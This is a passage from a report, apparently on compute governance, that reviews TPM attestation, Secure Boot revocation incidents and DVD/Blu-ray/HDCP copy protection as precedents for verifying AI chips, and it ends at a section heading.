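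Microsoft gave up most of Palladium in stages. In June 2003, Directions on Microsoft's *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2003) warned that hardware makers might balk at designing the new components without knowing whether customers wanted them. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB* cited company officials who said that partners were unwilling to rewrite their applications. Microsoft denied that it had cancelled the project, and a product manager told eWeek (2004) that it was "alive and kicking". By 2005, officials confirmed to IT World Canada that the next version of Windows would contain only a small part of the plan, secure startup, which protects the data on a lost laptop. Microsoft later sold it as BitLocker. Schoen (2005), who attended the company's hardware conference that year, reported that Microsoft had left out support for remote attestation.

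The public campaign may have made customers and partners less interested, but the officials blamed the retreat on the cost of rewriting software. A simpler chip that required no rewriting survived.

### Why remote attestation lagged

PC makers kept putting TPMs in their machines, mainly those they sold to businesses. Microsoft added features that used the chip to every major version of Windows from Vista to Windows 10, according to its *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015). Most of this use was local, such as protecting disk keys.

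Remote attestation needed several things that nobody had much reason to supply, including a certificate for each TPM's identity key. IBM could have recorded the public half of each key at the factory and issued certificates later, but Safford wrote in 2002 that IBM had never done so because no customer had asked.

Verifiers would also have had to keep up with the variety of PCs. If 50 versions of the firmware, 20 boot loaders and 30 versions of an operating system were in circulation, a healthy PC could end with any of 30,000 register values. With the log, a verifier only has to recognise 100 fingerprints, but someone still has to collect them from many manufacturers and add new ones with every update.

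Finally, a business that required attestation would have turned away customers whose PCs lacked a usable TPM. If 10% of a bank's customers had one, the requirement would have shut out the other 90%, while accepting both groups would have let a fraudster use a PC without the chip. According to secret.club (2021), a site run by security researchers, a large majority of consumer machines had lacked a TPM until recently. Services could not require attestation when so few customers had it, and without that requirement customers had little reason to want it.

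Employers could verify their own laptops more easily. With Microsoft's attestation service, a company can block a laptop from company files until the service confirms that the laptop started properly. Unlike someone verifying compliance with AI rules, the company bought the laptops, has a list of them and controls the files.

### Windows 11 and the PCs left behind

Microsoft broke the deadlock in 2021 by requiring TPM 2.0, the current version of the specification, for Windows 11. It explained in *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud* that the chip would keep encryption keys and login credentials away from malicious software and let business customers check the health of their machines. Microsoft cited its own survey, in which 83% of businesses had suffered an attack on firmware and only 29% were spending money to protect it. It added that its "secured-core" PCs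 were twice as resistant to infection. Those PCs have several other protections, so the comparison does not show how much the TPM contributes.

The secret.club group revived the arguments of 2003. They accepted that disk encryption was valuable, but doubted the survey and called successful firmware attacks incredibly rare. They thought the requirement mattered because it would give Palladium the installed base it had lacked. Each TPM has a key tied to its maker, so a service could choose which makers' chips to accept as well as which software. They noted that owners could get round the installation check but still could not satisfy a service that demanded attestation.

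Microsoft could press PC owners to move to Windows 11 because it controlled security updates. It ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Neowin reported that owners of older PCs could buy another 12 months of updates for $30. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) described the rising annual cost of staying on Windows 10 as the main reason users were switching. Microsoft refused to relax Windows 11's TPM 2.0 requirement, calling it "non-negotiable". Petri's *No U-Turn on Windows 11 TPM Requirement* reported that a PC running Windows 11 without TPM 2.0 displays a warning and may miss updates.

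Users were still slow to move to Windows 11. DoNews' *Win11以68.6%份额居首，Win10回升至30.14%* (2026), a machine-written summary of figures from the web-traffic firm Statcounter, put Windows 11 at 68.6% of desktop Windows use in August 2026 and Windows 10 at 30.14%. Windows 10's share had risen by a quarter of a percentage point in a month, ten months after its ordinary support ended. By early October, five years after the launch of Windows 11, the newer system's share had passed 70%, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026).

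It is harder to estimate how many PCs the TPM rule itself left behind. Microsoft counted more than 1 billion Windows users in 2021, and Statcounter's 30% share for Windows 10 would make about 300 million of them. This is a rough guide to the number of Windows 10 PCs, because Statcounter measures web traffic and some people share a PC or own several. It also overstates the number that cannot upgrade, since some owners have suitable hardware but prefer the old system, and others have a TPM inside the processor that is switched off. Windows 11 also requires a fairly recent processor, which excludes some PCs that have the right TPM. Windows Central's *Microsoft makes its stringent TPM 2.0 Windows 11 upgrade requirement "non-negotiable"* warned that the requirement could lead to the largest single jump ever in junked and unsupported PCs.

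The owner of a PC that no longer gets updates bears most of the growing risk, and so has a reason to pay for updates or replace the PC. An old AI chip that cannot attest is a problem mainly for the verifier, while its owner loses nothing by keeping it and may even value it more because no one can check it.

### Games that require a TPM

Online games have given consumers another reason to have the chip. Riot Games began requiring TPM 2.0 to play *Valorant* on Windows 11 in 2021, and Activision required it for the PC version of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* in 2025. Anderson had listed reducing cheating in games among the possible uses of trusted computing in 2003.

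A player who cheats controls the PC, much as a prover controls its chips, and may load the cheating software before the game's protection starts. A TPM's record can help expose this. The game company can also turn away a suspect PC, as a video service can, because the match runs on its servers.

The games could introduce the rule because the chip was already common, mostly because Microsoft required it for Windows 11. In June 2026, more than 70% of PC gamers surveyed by Steam, the largest PC games store, used Windows 11 (Hales, 2026, *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam*). A publisher that had imposed the same rule ten years earlier would have lost many more customers.

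### China's Trusted Cryptography Module

China built its own equivalent of the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). According to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, China's encryption regulator began in 2007 to treat TPMs as core encryption products, which foreign and foreign-invested companies could neither make nor sell there. A US embassy cable (WikiLeaks 2008) dates the TCM's specifications to December 2007. In March 2008, nine Chinese ministries and agencies also limited government purchases of encryption products for national security uses to an approved catalogue.

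The older TPM used a fixed set of algorithms, including the hash function SHA-1, while China wanted to use its own national algorithms. If two PCs load identical software but one calculates H with SHA-1 and the other with China's SM3, their registers will hold unrelated values. A verifier that supports only SHA-1 cannot repeat the second PC's calculation.

TPM 2.0 lets a maker add or replace algorithms. The formula for extending a register is the same for any hash function, and a chip can keep a separate set of registers for each one. The Trusted Computing Group (2015) announced that TPM 2.0 had become an international standard with the votes of 23 countries, including China, Russia and the United States but not Germany. DIN, the German standards body, had asked for the draft to be withdrawn because it did not guarantee the control over protected systems that the German government had demanded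 in 2012. The government's objection was much the same as Schoen's.

China's revised TCM specification, the National Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), took effect in July 2021. It takes its commands and data structures from the international TPM 2.0 standard but keeps China's national algorithms: SM2 for signatures and public-key encryption, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encrypting data. Software written for one chip should therefore need much less change to work with the other than it did in 2007.

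The markets remain partly separate. Lenovo's server manual page *Enable TPM/TCM* states that customers in mainland China cannot use the built-in TPM but can install a TCM or TPM on an adapter card. China also planned to revise its own trusted computing standard for servers in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology* (2025).

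Shared commands let a foreign verifier read a TCM's report, and support for SM2 and SM3 lets the verifier check the signature and recompute the hash. The international standard does not specify whether the verifier should accept the root key of the Chinese authority that certified the chip.

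## Secure Boot and the 2026 change of certificates

Secure Boot, the PC industry's standard, can stop a PC from starting a program, whereas a TPM records which programs start but cannot stop them. Microsoft introduced Secure Boot with Windows 8 in 2012 to block bootkits, malicious programs that load before the operating system and can therefore hide from antivirus software.

The check depends on certificates stored in the firmware, and the ones Microsoft issued in 2011 all expired during 2026. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive put the number of devices involved at more than one billion. By then, three failures had forced Microsoft and the PC makers to withdraw trust from software or keys on machines in use.

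### Four stores in the firmware

Each PC's firmware holds four stores of certificates and hashes, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes in *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025).

| Store | What it holds | Whose signature can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | One certificate, normally from the PC's maker | The PC's maker |
| Key exchange key | Certificates of those who may edit the two lists below, normally Microsoft and the maker | The holder of the platform key |
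| Allowed list | Certificates and hashes of software that may start | Anyone with a key exchange key, or the holder of the platform key |
| Forbidden list | Certificates and hashes of software that may not start | Anyone with a key exchange key, or the holder of the platform key |

The firmware checks the forbidden list first and blocks any program that matches an entry there, even if its signature is otherwise valid. Any other program runs only if it matches the allowed list. Microsoft can therefore revoke a program just by adding it to the forbidden list, provided the entry reaches the PC.

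Only the platform key and the key exchange key control who may change the lists, and neither can be used to approve a start-up program directly. Owners can replace any of the four stores through the PC's settings, but the NSA notes that most owners find Microsoft's decisions good enough.

Secure Boot works only inside the PC and cannot prove anything to an outsider. However, a TPM can record the contents of the four stores in one of its registers, and a verifier can then learn about them through attestation. The NSA warns administrators not to assume that a PC with a TPM or an encrypted disk has Secure Boot switched on.

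### How Microsoft came to sign Linux

Redmond Channel Partner (2024) reported that Microsoft requires PC makers to install its certificates on the Windows PCs they sell. Almost every PC therefore accepts software that Microsoft has signed. Linux is a free operating system that many organisations distribute in their own versions, and none of these distributors had a certificate installed as widely. Each could have asked every PC maker to add its certificate, but small distributors had little chance of persuading them all. The distributors could also have set up their own signing authority, but it would have been expensive to run securely and would still have needed the PC makers' agreement.

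In 2012 the developers of Fedora, one of the larger versions of Linux, chose to use Microsoft's signing service for a one-off fee of $99. Other distributors did the same. Microsoft signs a small program called shim, which carries the distributor's own certificate. The firmware accepts shim because of Microsoft's signature, and shim accepts the distributor's boot loader and operating system. Distributors can update Linux without going back to Microsoft unless they change shim itself.

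This arrangement let Linux run on PCs whose makers had never dealt with its distributors. It also made one company, Microsoft, responsible for approving its competitors' software and revoking that approval. Microsoft's signature on a single shim covers everything the distributor later signs, including programs that turn out to be faulty.

### BootHole and the shortage of space

In July 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most versions of Linux use. The flaw could let malicious software run during start-up despite Secure Boot. Distributors repaired GRUB quickly, but Red Hat's first repair left some customers' machines unable to start, and the company had to issue another.

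The old copies were harder to deal with because they still had valid signatures, so an attacker could install one on a fully repaired PC. Each distributor had built and signed its own copies, and a hash on the forbidden list blocks only one exact file. According to shim's developers, Microsoft and the distributors had to add 150 hashes and three certificates, which took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically reserve for the list. Each hash entry needs 48 bytes, 32 for the hash and 16 for a label showing who added it, so the hashes take up 7,200 bytes and the certificates most of the rest. The full 32 kilobytes had room for about three incidents of this size. The NSA reports that some older devices could not hold all the new entries.

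Shim's developers responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting, which revokes start-up programs by a security generation number. Each program carries this number in the part its distributor signs, and developers raise it when they repair a serious fault. The PC stores a minimum for each kind of program, and shim will not run anything below it. If the repaired GRUB is generation 2, a minimum of 2 blocks every distributor's older copies at once. The new minimum takes a few characters of storage, however many copies exist.

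The scheme depends on shim to make the comparison, but copies of shim older than the scheme don't make it. Microsoft and the distributors still have to put those copies on the forbidden list one by one, so someone has to remember that they exist. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) reported in July that PCs enforcing Secure Boot had still been accepting 11 old copies of shim. *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* (Harper, 2026) reported that outdated copies had made it possible to bypass Secure Boot for more than a decade.

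Revocation by version number can also stop machines that their owners want to use. In August 2024 a Windows update raised the minimum versions, and some PCs with both Windows and Linux installed could no longer start Linux. Microsoft had meant to exempt these PCs, but the update did not recognise all of them.

### BlackLotus and the recovery discs

BlackLotus was a bootkit that criminals could buy for about $5,000, and it used a flaw in the program that starts Windows to get past Secure Boot. Microsoft had repaired the flaw more than a year before the security company ESET published an analysis of BlackLotus in March 2023, but PCs would still run the older, flawed versions because Microsoft had signed those too. According to the NSA, infected machines still showed Secure Boot as active and enforcing its rules.

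Again there were too many old copies to list. The NSA says that their hashes would have exceeded the memory available for the forbidden list on many devices. Microsoft could instead use a single entry to forbid the 2011 certificate under which it had signed every copy of its boot manager. But the current boot manager also depended on that certificate, as did the installation discs, recovery drives and backups that Windows users had made since 2012. If Microsoft had forbidden it immediately, PCs with the repaired software would have failed to start, and so would their recovery drives.

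Microsoft therefore divided the change into stages. In May 2023 it released the revocation but left it switched off, so that owners could update their recovery media before applying it themselves. An owner who applied it could not undo it while Secure Boot stayed on, even by wiping the disk. Microsoft planned to make the revocation compulsory in early 2024 but later postponed this.

In February 2024 Redmond Channel Partner reported the next stage of Microsoft's response to BlackLotus. Microsoft would offer a replacement certificate, issued in 2023, as an optional update that owners had to install manually, and it promised to withhold the update from devices that showed problems. This tied the response to the wider replacement of the 2011 certificates, because Microsoft could not safely block the old certificate on a PC until the new one was installed.

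### PKfail and the keys meant for testing

PKfail, which the security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024, affected the platform key itself. Makers had sold PCs with platform keys that their suppliers had intended only for testing, and some of the certificates had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. Some of the matching private keys had become public. Binarly listed several hundred affected models from about ten makers, including Acer, Dell, HP and Lenovo, with firmware released over 12 years.

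Anyone who obtained the private key for one of these models could in principle authorise changes to all four stores. Microsoft could not fix this through the forbidden list, because the list applies to start-up programs and the same key can be used to change the list. Each maker had to issue firmware with a proper platform key, and each owner had to install it. Owners of models that were no longer supported could only replace the keys by hand or leave the test key in place. The NSA now advises organisations to inspect the four stores on newly bought machines, which many organisations had never done.

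Makers can limit the damage from a leaked platform key by giving every PC its own. The NSA mentions that some particularly sensitive devices have a unique platform key. But the maker must then sign any change to the key exchange key separately for each PC. When the 2011 certificates approached expiry, makers that used one platform key for a whole model needed only one signature for all PCs of that model.

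### Replacing the 2011 certificates

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists the certificates and their successors.

| 2011 certificate | What it vouched for | Expired in 2026 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | 24 June | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | Other companies' start-up software, including shim, and firmware on add-in cards | 27 June | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
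| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | The Windows boot loader | 19 October | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Microsoft split one of the certificates in two so that a PC can accept the firmware on a graphics card, for example, without also accepting every boot loader Microsoft has signed for other companies.

To move a PC to the new certificates, Microsoft and the maker have to go through the same hierarchy that protects the stores.

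1. Microsoft signs an instruction to add the 2023 certificates to the allowed list, using its old key exchange key, which the PC already accepts.
2. The PC's maker uses its platform key to sign an instruction that adds Microsoft's new key exchange key.
3. Windows passes both instructions to the firmware, which checks the signatures and changes the stores.
4. Windows installs a boot manager that Microsoft has signed under the 2023 certificate.

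Microsoft cannot complete the second step alone. In a June 2026 notice to owners whose updates had failed, Microsoft (2026) explained that only the original manufacturer can authorise changes at this level. If that manufacturer has closed, lost its key or stopped supporting an old model, its customers' PCs may keep the 2011 key exchange key permanently.

PC firmware checks whether a program's certificate is in its stores and ignores the expiry date, so the expiries did not stop any PC from starting, and software that Microsoft signed before the deadline still runs. The verifier in an attestation scheme normally rejects an expired certificate. If PC firmware had done the same, every machine without the replacement certificates could have stopped working between June and October.

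The expiry ended Microsoft's ability to sign anything new under the old certificates. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without the 2023 certificates still installs ordinary Windows updates but receives no further fixes to the boot manager and no new entries for the forbidden list. Secure Boot still blocks previously known threats, but the PC misses protections released later. Some later software from other companies may not start. For example, a PC that accepts only the 2011 certificate will refuse a new copy of shim that Microsoft has signed only under the 2023 one.

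Windows Latest (2026) explained that a PC with only the 2011 key exchange key can accept additions to the forbidden list only if Microsoft signs them with that key, which expired on 24 June. Three weeks later, on 15 July, TechSpot reported on the 11 old copies of shim. If Microsoft blocked those copies with an addition signed only with the new key, PCs that had missed the change would still accept them.

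### Which PCs received the new certificates

Microsoft included the 2023 certificates in its Windows updates from May 2025 but did not at first apply them automatically. It was worried about faulty firmware, since an error while changing the stores could leave a PC unable to start. It therefore grouped PCs by hardware and firmware, watched how the change went in each group, and extended it to groups with a good record. Microsoft (2026) describes five categories:

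- high confidence, for groups in which the update has demonstrably worked;
- temporarily paused, where there is a known fault that Microsoft and the maker are trying to resolve;
- not supported, where the hardware or firmware cannot take the automatic update;
- under observation, where Microsoft has too little evidence so far;
- no data, for PCs that Microsoft has never seen in its update records.

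The first high-confidence groups received the certificates in January 2026, and the June 2026 update extended them to many more machines. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026) reported that Microsoft then had high confidence in the vast majority of supported consumer PCs for which it had diagnostic data. Organisations that manage their own machines set their own schedules. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Secure Boot Certificate Expiration 2026* lists 20 staff machines in February, a group of 71 in early March and a larger group two weeks later.

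In July, WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported that Microsoft had suspended the certificate change for certain PCs because incompatible firmware could prevent them from starting. Their owners had to wait for motherboard makers to issue new firmware. Other owners saw a message that their PC could not take the automatic update, in some cases because the maker no longer supported the model.

Microsoft has described the results only in words. On 24 June, its *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) stated that "many" individuals and organisations had finished and that others were "close behind". It gave no totals for PCs updated, blocked or out of firmware support. Small percentages matter at this scale, since 1% of a billion devices is 10 million.

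The statement about the "vast majority" also leaves out PCs that run unsupported versions of Windows, PCs that organisations manage themselves, and PCs that send Microsoft no diagnostic data. A verifier that receives 70 reports from 70 declared chips has a similar problem, because it cannot tell from those reports how many chips were not declared. Microsoft at least lists "no data" as a category, but it cannot count the PCs in it.

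Many of the PCs left without the new certificates probably run Windows 10. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) confirms that only supported versions of Windows get the certificates. Of the roughly 300 million PCs still using Windows 10, only those with extended updates remained in support. It is unclear how many had them, and some of the others may have received the certificates before ordinary support ended.

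Newer PCs needed less work. Microsoft's Surface computers, for example, have come with the 2023 certificates since the 2024 models. The problem will therefore shrink as people replace their machines. Owners can still update capable PCs after the expiry dates, because the firmware continues to accept the old signatures on the update instructions.

Hicks (2025) updated his guide for administrators, *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026*, in November 2026, by which time all three certificates had expired. He reported that PCs without the replacements still started normally and received ordinary updates. He also noted that Microsoft had published requirements for a further set of certificates, designed to withstand quantum computers, so makers will have to repeat much of the work.

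### Blocking old software or keeping machines running

The replacement added new certificates without withdrawing the old ones. A fully updated PC normally accepts software signed under either set, including the old boot managers that made BlackLotus possible, unless Microsoft or the owner has blocked them. To block all the old boot managers at once, Microsoft would have to put the 2011 Windows certificate on the forbidden list.

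Microsoft said it had no immediate plan to apply the revocation automatically, because doing so would affect PCs that start from a network or an external drive. Organisations could apply it themselves once they had updated everything their PCs start from. According to the German consultancy five9s (2026), Microsoft intends to revoke the old certificate only after its data show that enough PCs have the new certificates. Five9s added that a PC without the 2023 certificate would no longer start once the old one was on the forbidden list.

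As a rough illustration, suppose 95% of a billion PCs have the new certificates. If Microsoft revoked the old certificate everywhere, up to 50 million PCs, most of them in good condition, would no longer start. Revoking it only on PCs with the new certificates would spare those machines. The other 950 million would still start from their own disks, but some owners would discover, perhaps during an emergency, that an old recovery drive no longer worked. If Microsoft waits, its customers avoid both problems, but PCs whose owners have done everything asked of them will still accept old software with known weaknesses.

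Waiting is often reasonable for PCs. An attacker usually needs considerable access to a PC to install an old boot manager, whereas a failed start affects the owner at once. Microsoft also gets the complaints when working PCs stop starting, and their owners may turn Secure Boot off. Microsoft advises against that because a PC loses more protection without Secure Boot than with expired certificates.

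Even an updated PC can fail to start if its owner resets the firmware to factory settings that lack the 2023 certificate, because Secure Boot will block the new boot manager. The owner then has to restore the certificate from a specially prepared USB drive. Microsoft gives this as a reason to install the PC maker's firmware update as well as the Windows update, but some makers no longer issue firmware updates.

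Microsoft will have less room for leniency in 2027, when another set of certificates expires. PCs use these to confirm that they are connected to Microsoft's genuine update servers. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) gives the expiry dates as 17 May and 19 June. Pogorelec (2026), in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*, warned that unprepared PCs could stop receiving security fixes altogether, whereas in 2026 an outdated PC lost only the updates that protect its start-up.

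A verifier of AI chips would face the same choice between strict and lenient revocation, but delay would harm different people. A PC's owner wants weak software blocked because they are the likely victim, whereas a prover that intends to cheat would welcome a long period when the verifier still accepted old firmware with a known weakness. At the H100's rated speed, 1,000 chips could reach the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft limit of 10^24 operations in under 12 days, so a 90-day grace period would be long enough for seven such runs.

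The verifier could shorten the period, for example with the three-month update lock that Petrie and colleagues propose, but this could harm honest owners. PC makers had years of notice of the 2026 deadline, and some still had no working firmware update when it arrived. If the maker of an AI chip with such a lock were equally late, its customers' chips would stop working even if they had broken no rules.

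## Copy protection on DVD and Blu-ray discs

Copy protection on film discs works against the player's owner, who keeps the device at home and may want to copy what it plays. A prover with its own AI chips is in a similar position, so film discs are in this respect a closer precedent than Secure Boot, which mostly protects a PC's owner from other people.

Film studios and electronics makers could not repair their DVD copy protection after it failed in 1999, so they designed the Blu-ray system to let them revoke individual players.

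### Shared keys on DVD

DVDs went on sale in 1996 with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted each film. The disc stored about 400 encrypted copies of the film's key, one for each "player key" in the system. A manufacturer built its player key into its players, which used it to decrypt the matching copy.

In principle, the studios could revoke a player key by omitting from new discs the copy of the disc key encrypted with that player key. But if a maker had sold two million players with the same key, all of them would have stopped playing new films, even though nearly all their owners had done nothing wrong. Most players had no way to receive a new key.

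In 1999 a key in a licensed player program was poorly hidden, and programmers published DeCSS, which let people copy DVDs on a PC. CSS encryption was also weak, and other makers' keys soon became known, so withdrawing one key would have achieved little. Studios still sold discs with CSS because the players in people's homes could not decrypt anything else. DVD sales kept growing for several years, which suggests that most customers still bought films after copying became easy.

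### Licences and anti-circumvention law

Player makers joined the system because a player without keys could play almost none of the studios' films. To get keys, they had to sign a licence, which could impose rules unrelated to decryption. The CSS licence, for example, required players to refuse discs from other regions.

Blu-ray's Advanced Access Content System (AACS) uses the same method. Its licensing company, AACS LA, has eight founders: Disney, Warner Bros., Sony, Panasonic, Toshiba, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Under AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), a maker pays $25,000 to $40,000 a year in administrative fees, plus fees for keys. The maker must keep secret keys in a locked safe or equally secure electronic storage, and must name the few employees who may handle them. It must also give an independent expert the details needed to check a product's compliance, though not its source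 code.

A maker whose leak of confidential material causes serious harm owes $1 million. A maker whose products fail to protect the system or the films owes $8 million, unless it corrects the fault in time. Qualifying film studios, as well as the licensing company, can sue for these sums. Licensed players must also check soundtracks for an inaudible watermark that identifies copies recorded in a cinema, so a maker has to restrict what its players do with copies that never had AACS encryption.

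The licence binds only companies that sign it, so the studios relied on anti-circumvention law against everyone else. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking the technical protection on copyrighted works and distributing tools for doing so. In 2000 a federal court in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing DeCSS, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2001. In Norway, where the law was different, courts acquitted one of the program's authors in 2003.

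The law worked better against companies than against individuals. DeCSS remained easy to find online, but in 2009 a US court stopped the software company RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, a program that saved DVDs to a PC's disk. RealNetworks had a CSS licence, but the court found that the program probably violated both the licence and the DMCA.

A verifier could use similar contracts and laws against chipmakers and AI companies within its jurisdiction, but not easily against a rival government, which can refuse to sign the contract and can change its own laws.

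### How AACS revokes a player

Home players may never connect to the internet, so AACS LA cannot rely on sending them a list of revoked devices. Instead, new discs carry the revocation information.

1. AACS LA gives the maker a set of secret keys for each player.
2. Each disc contains a Media Key Block, which holds many encrypted copies of one "media key".
3. The player looks for a copy that one of its own keys can open.
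4. It uses the media key to unlock the film's key, and then the film.

A revoked player cannot decrypt any copy of the disc's key. The simplest way to ensure this would be to encrypt a separate copy for each player that has not been revoked, but a disc for a million players would then need about a million copies.

Naor, Naor and Lotspiech proposed a much shorter method, called subset difference, in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001). AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification for the shared cryptography, uses the same method, according to its contents list.

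The method arranges the devices as the leaves of a binary tree. It assigns a key to each group made up of one branch with a smaller branch within it removed. A device can calculate the keys of all the groups it belongs to, and no others.

For example, take eight devices and revoke numbers 1 and 3. Devices 1 to 4 form the left half of the tree, and 5 to 8 form the right half. The method covers the six remaining devices with three groups:

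- devices 1 and 2, with device 1 removed, which leaves device 2;
- devices 3 and 4, with device 3 removed, which leaves device 4;
- all eight devices, with the left half removed, which leaves devices 5 to 8.

The disc then needs three copies of the media key instead of six. In general, with r revoked devices, it needs at most

2r − 1

copies, however many devices remain. Even if the owners of all the revoked devices pooled their keys, they could not open any of the copies.

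Each device belongs to a very large number of groups, so storing a key for each would take too much memory. The device instead stores a small set of secret values and calculates the keys from them. For the branch k levels above it, it needs k of these values. In a tree for N devices, it therefore stores 1 + 2 + … + log₂N values, plus one more for the case in which no device is revoked. The total is

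½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1.

Suppose AACS LA has revoked 1,000 of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) devices. The disc needs at most 2 × 1,000 − 1 = 1,999 copies, and each device stores ½ × 400 + ½ × 20 + 1 = 211 values. Naor and colleagues' simulations of random revocations averaged about 1.25 copies per revoked device, which would be 1,250 here.

At 16 bytes each, 1,999 copies take up about 32 kilobytes, plus a little more for labels. That would fill Secure Boot's forbidden list on a typical PC, but a Blu-ray disc holds at least 25 gigabytes, so AACS has far more room to revoke devices.

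Naor and colleagues also described a simpler version, in which every group is a complete branch. A device would store only about 20 keys, but the disc could need around 10,000 copies. Subset difference therefore needs about ten times as much storage in each device but cuts the space used on the disc by about four-fifths.

They also compared their method, subset difference, with the system then used for DVD Audio, a music format. In the same three megabytes, that system could revoke about 10,000 devices, while subset difference could revoke 250,000. Part of the improvement comes from revoking whole branches at once. If one maker's devices all occupy a single branch, the disc can exclude them all in the space needed to exclude one device.

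A verifier that exchanges messages with every AI chip can look up each chip's key in a list, so it does not need the tree. The tree would be more useful in a data centre cut off from outside networks if its chips had to check one another, as Baker and colleagues propose for neighbouring chips in a cluster.

### The key leaks of 2007

In early 2007, hobbyists extracted AACS keys from player programs for PCs and published one that opened every AACS disc then on sale. AACS LA had designed the system to handle such leaks, and in April it announced that it was revoking the keys of the affected programs. Their makers offered customers free updates with new keys. Anyone who didn't install the update would be unable to play new films.

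Revocation worked as intended on the players. The old keys could not open discs pressed with the new Media Key Block, and makers of stand-alone players did not have to recall anything. Copies of a PC player program shared keys, as DVD players had, but they could download replacements.

Revocation did not keep films off the internet for long. Discs with the new block reached shops in late May 2007, and hobbyists had published the key to them by about the same time. At most, each revocation protected some new releases until someone extracted the next key.

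Revoking the leaked keys also did not protect discs already sold. AACS LA could not change the key blocks on those discs, so the leaked keys would always open them. If it had been able to, players with revoked keys would have stopped playing discs their owners already had.

AACS LA also tried to suppress the published key by sending legal notices to websites that displayed it. Users of the news site Digg reacted by posting the key repeatedly, and it spread much further than before.

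The current licence limits how long a shared key can be used. A maker that uses the same key in many copies of a product must be able to update those copies, and AACS LA revokes the key at the first scheduled change of the key block after 17 months, even if nobody has broken it. If a key leaks and no one notices, it can therefore open at most about a year and a half of new releases.

The licence also restricts early revocation. AACS LA must show, for example, that someone has copied or published a key, or that outsiders are likely to exploit a confirmed flaw very soon. A maker's breach of contract is not enough by itself. The maker has 15 days to respond to a notice and can take the dispute to an arbitrator, who aims to decide within a month. The US National Security Agency or a court can order a revocation without this process.

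If the key is shared, AACS LA then delays the new key block by 60 days, and may add another 90 if the maker has a workable repair. Disc makers must also keep discs with the new block off sale for 30 more days. These delays can total 180 days, not counting any time spent in arbitration.

The studios can tolerate this delay because a leaked key costs them only some sales. The same delay would be more serious for AI chips, since even 90 days would be long enough for several forbidden training runs.

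### HDCP and the loss of a master secret

AACS protects a film on the disc, but the player has to send the decrypted picture to a screen. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the picture again on the cable and checks that the device at the other end has a licence.

Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains how the original version of HDCP works. Every device has a public key and a private key. Intel's licensing authority calculates the private key from the public one using a single master secret that only it should know. When a player and a television connect, they exchange public keys, and each combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both get the same result, which they use to encrypt the film.

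In a toy version that uses multiplication, the master secret is 7 and each private key is 7 times its public key. A player with public key 3 has private key 21, and a television with public key 5 has private key 35. The player calculates 21 × 5 = 105, and the television calculates 35 × 3 = 105. If an unlicensed device chose public key 4 and guessed 20 as its private key, it would get 20 × 5 = 100, the television would get 35 × 4 = 140, and the connection would fail.

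Anyone can find the 7 in this example by division. The real master secret was much larger, but in 2001 Crosby and colleagues explained that it could be reconstructed from a modest number of devices' keys. Someone published it online in September 2010, and TechSpot's *Intel leaked HDCP master key is real but its no big deal* reported that Intel had confirmed it was genuine.

New discs could deliver HDCP's revocation list to players, but the list could block only particular public keys. Anyone with the master secret could make a working private key for any public key. In the toy version, a device whose public key, 4, was on the list could switch to public key 6, with private key 42, or copy an honest player's public key, 3. HDCP's public keys are 40-digit binary numbers with exactly 20 ones, so about 138 billion are possible. Listing them all would fill many Blu-ray discs and would also block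 every honest television.

The leak did less damage in practice than it could have in theory. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted a prediction that it would not cause the piracy that followed the failure of CSS, because exploiting the leak required special hardware, while DVDs could be copied with software alone. Hobbyists were also already extracting films directly from discs, so they had little need to record them from a cable.

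Intel expected its several hundred licensees to keep using HDCP, and pointed to the DMCA as a remedy against anyone who sold a device based on the leak. Princeton's CITP also predicted that mainstream makers would keep taking licences. It described HDCP as mainly a way to shape the electronics market, and on that view a licence was still valuable to a maker after the encryption was no longer secure.

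By then Intel had published HDCP 2, which uses certificates and standard public-key encryption instead of private keys derived from one secret. Ultra HD Blu-ray, the higher-resolution format that went on sale in 2016, requires a version of HDCP 2 to send the full picture to a television. Some early buyers of high-resolution televisions had sets without it, so their players had to send a lower-quality picture.

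A comparable leak would do less damage to attestation with certificates, as on the H100. Someone who stole a chipmaker's root key could certify counterfeit chips but could not calculate the private keys of genuine ones. A verifier that had already recorded the genuine chips' public keys could keep accepting them, provided the maker had kept no copies of the private keys. HDCP had no such fallback, because anyone with the master secret could calculate every device's key.

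### The phase-out of analogue outputs

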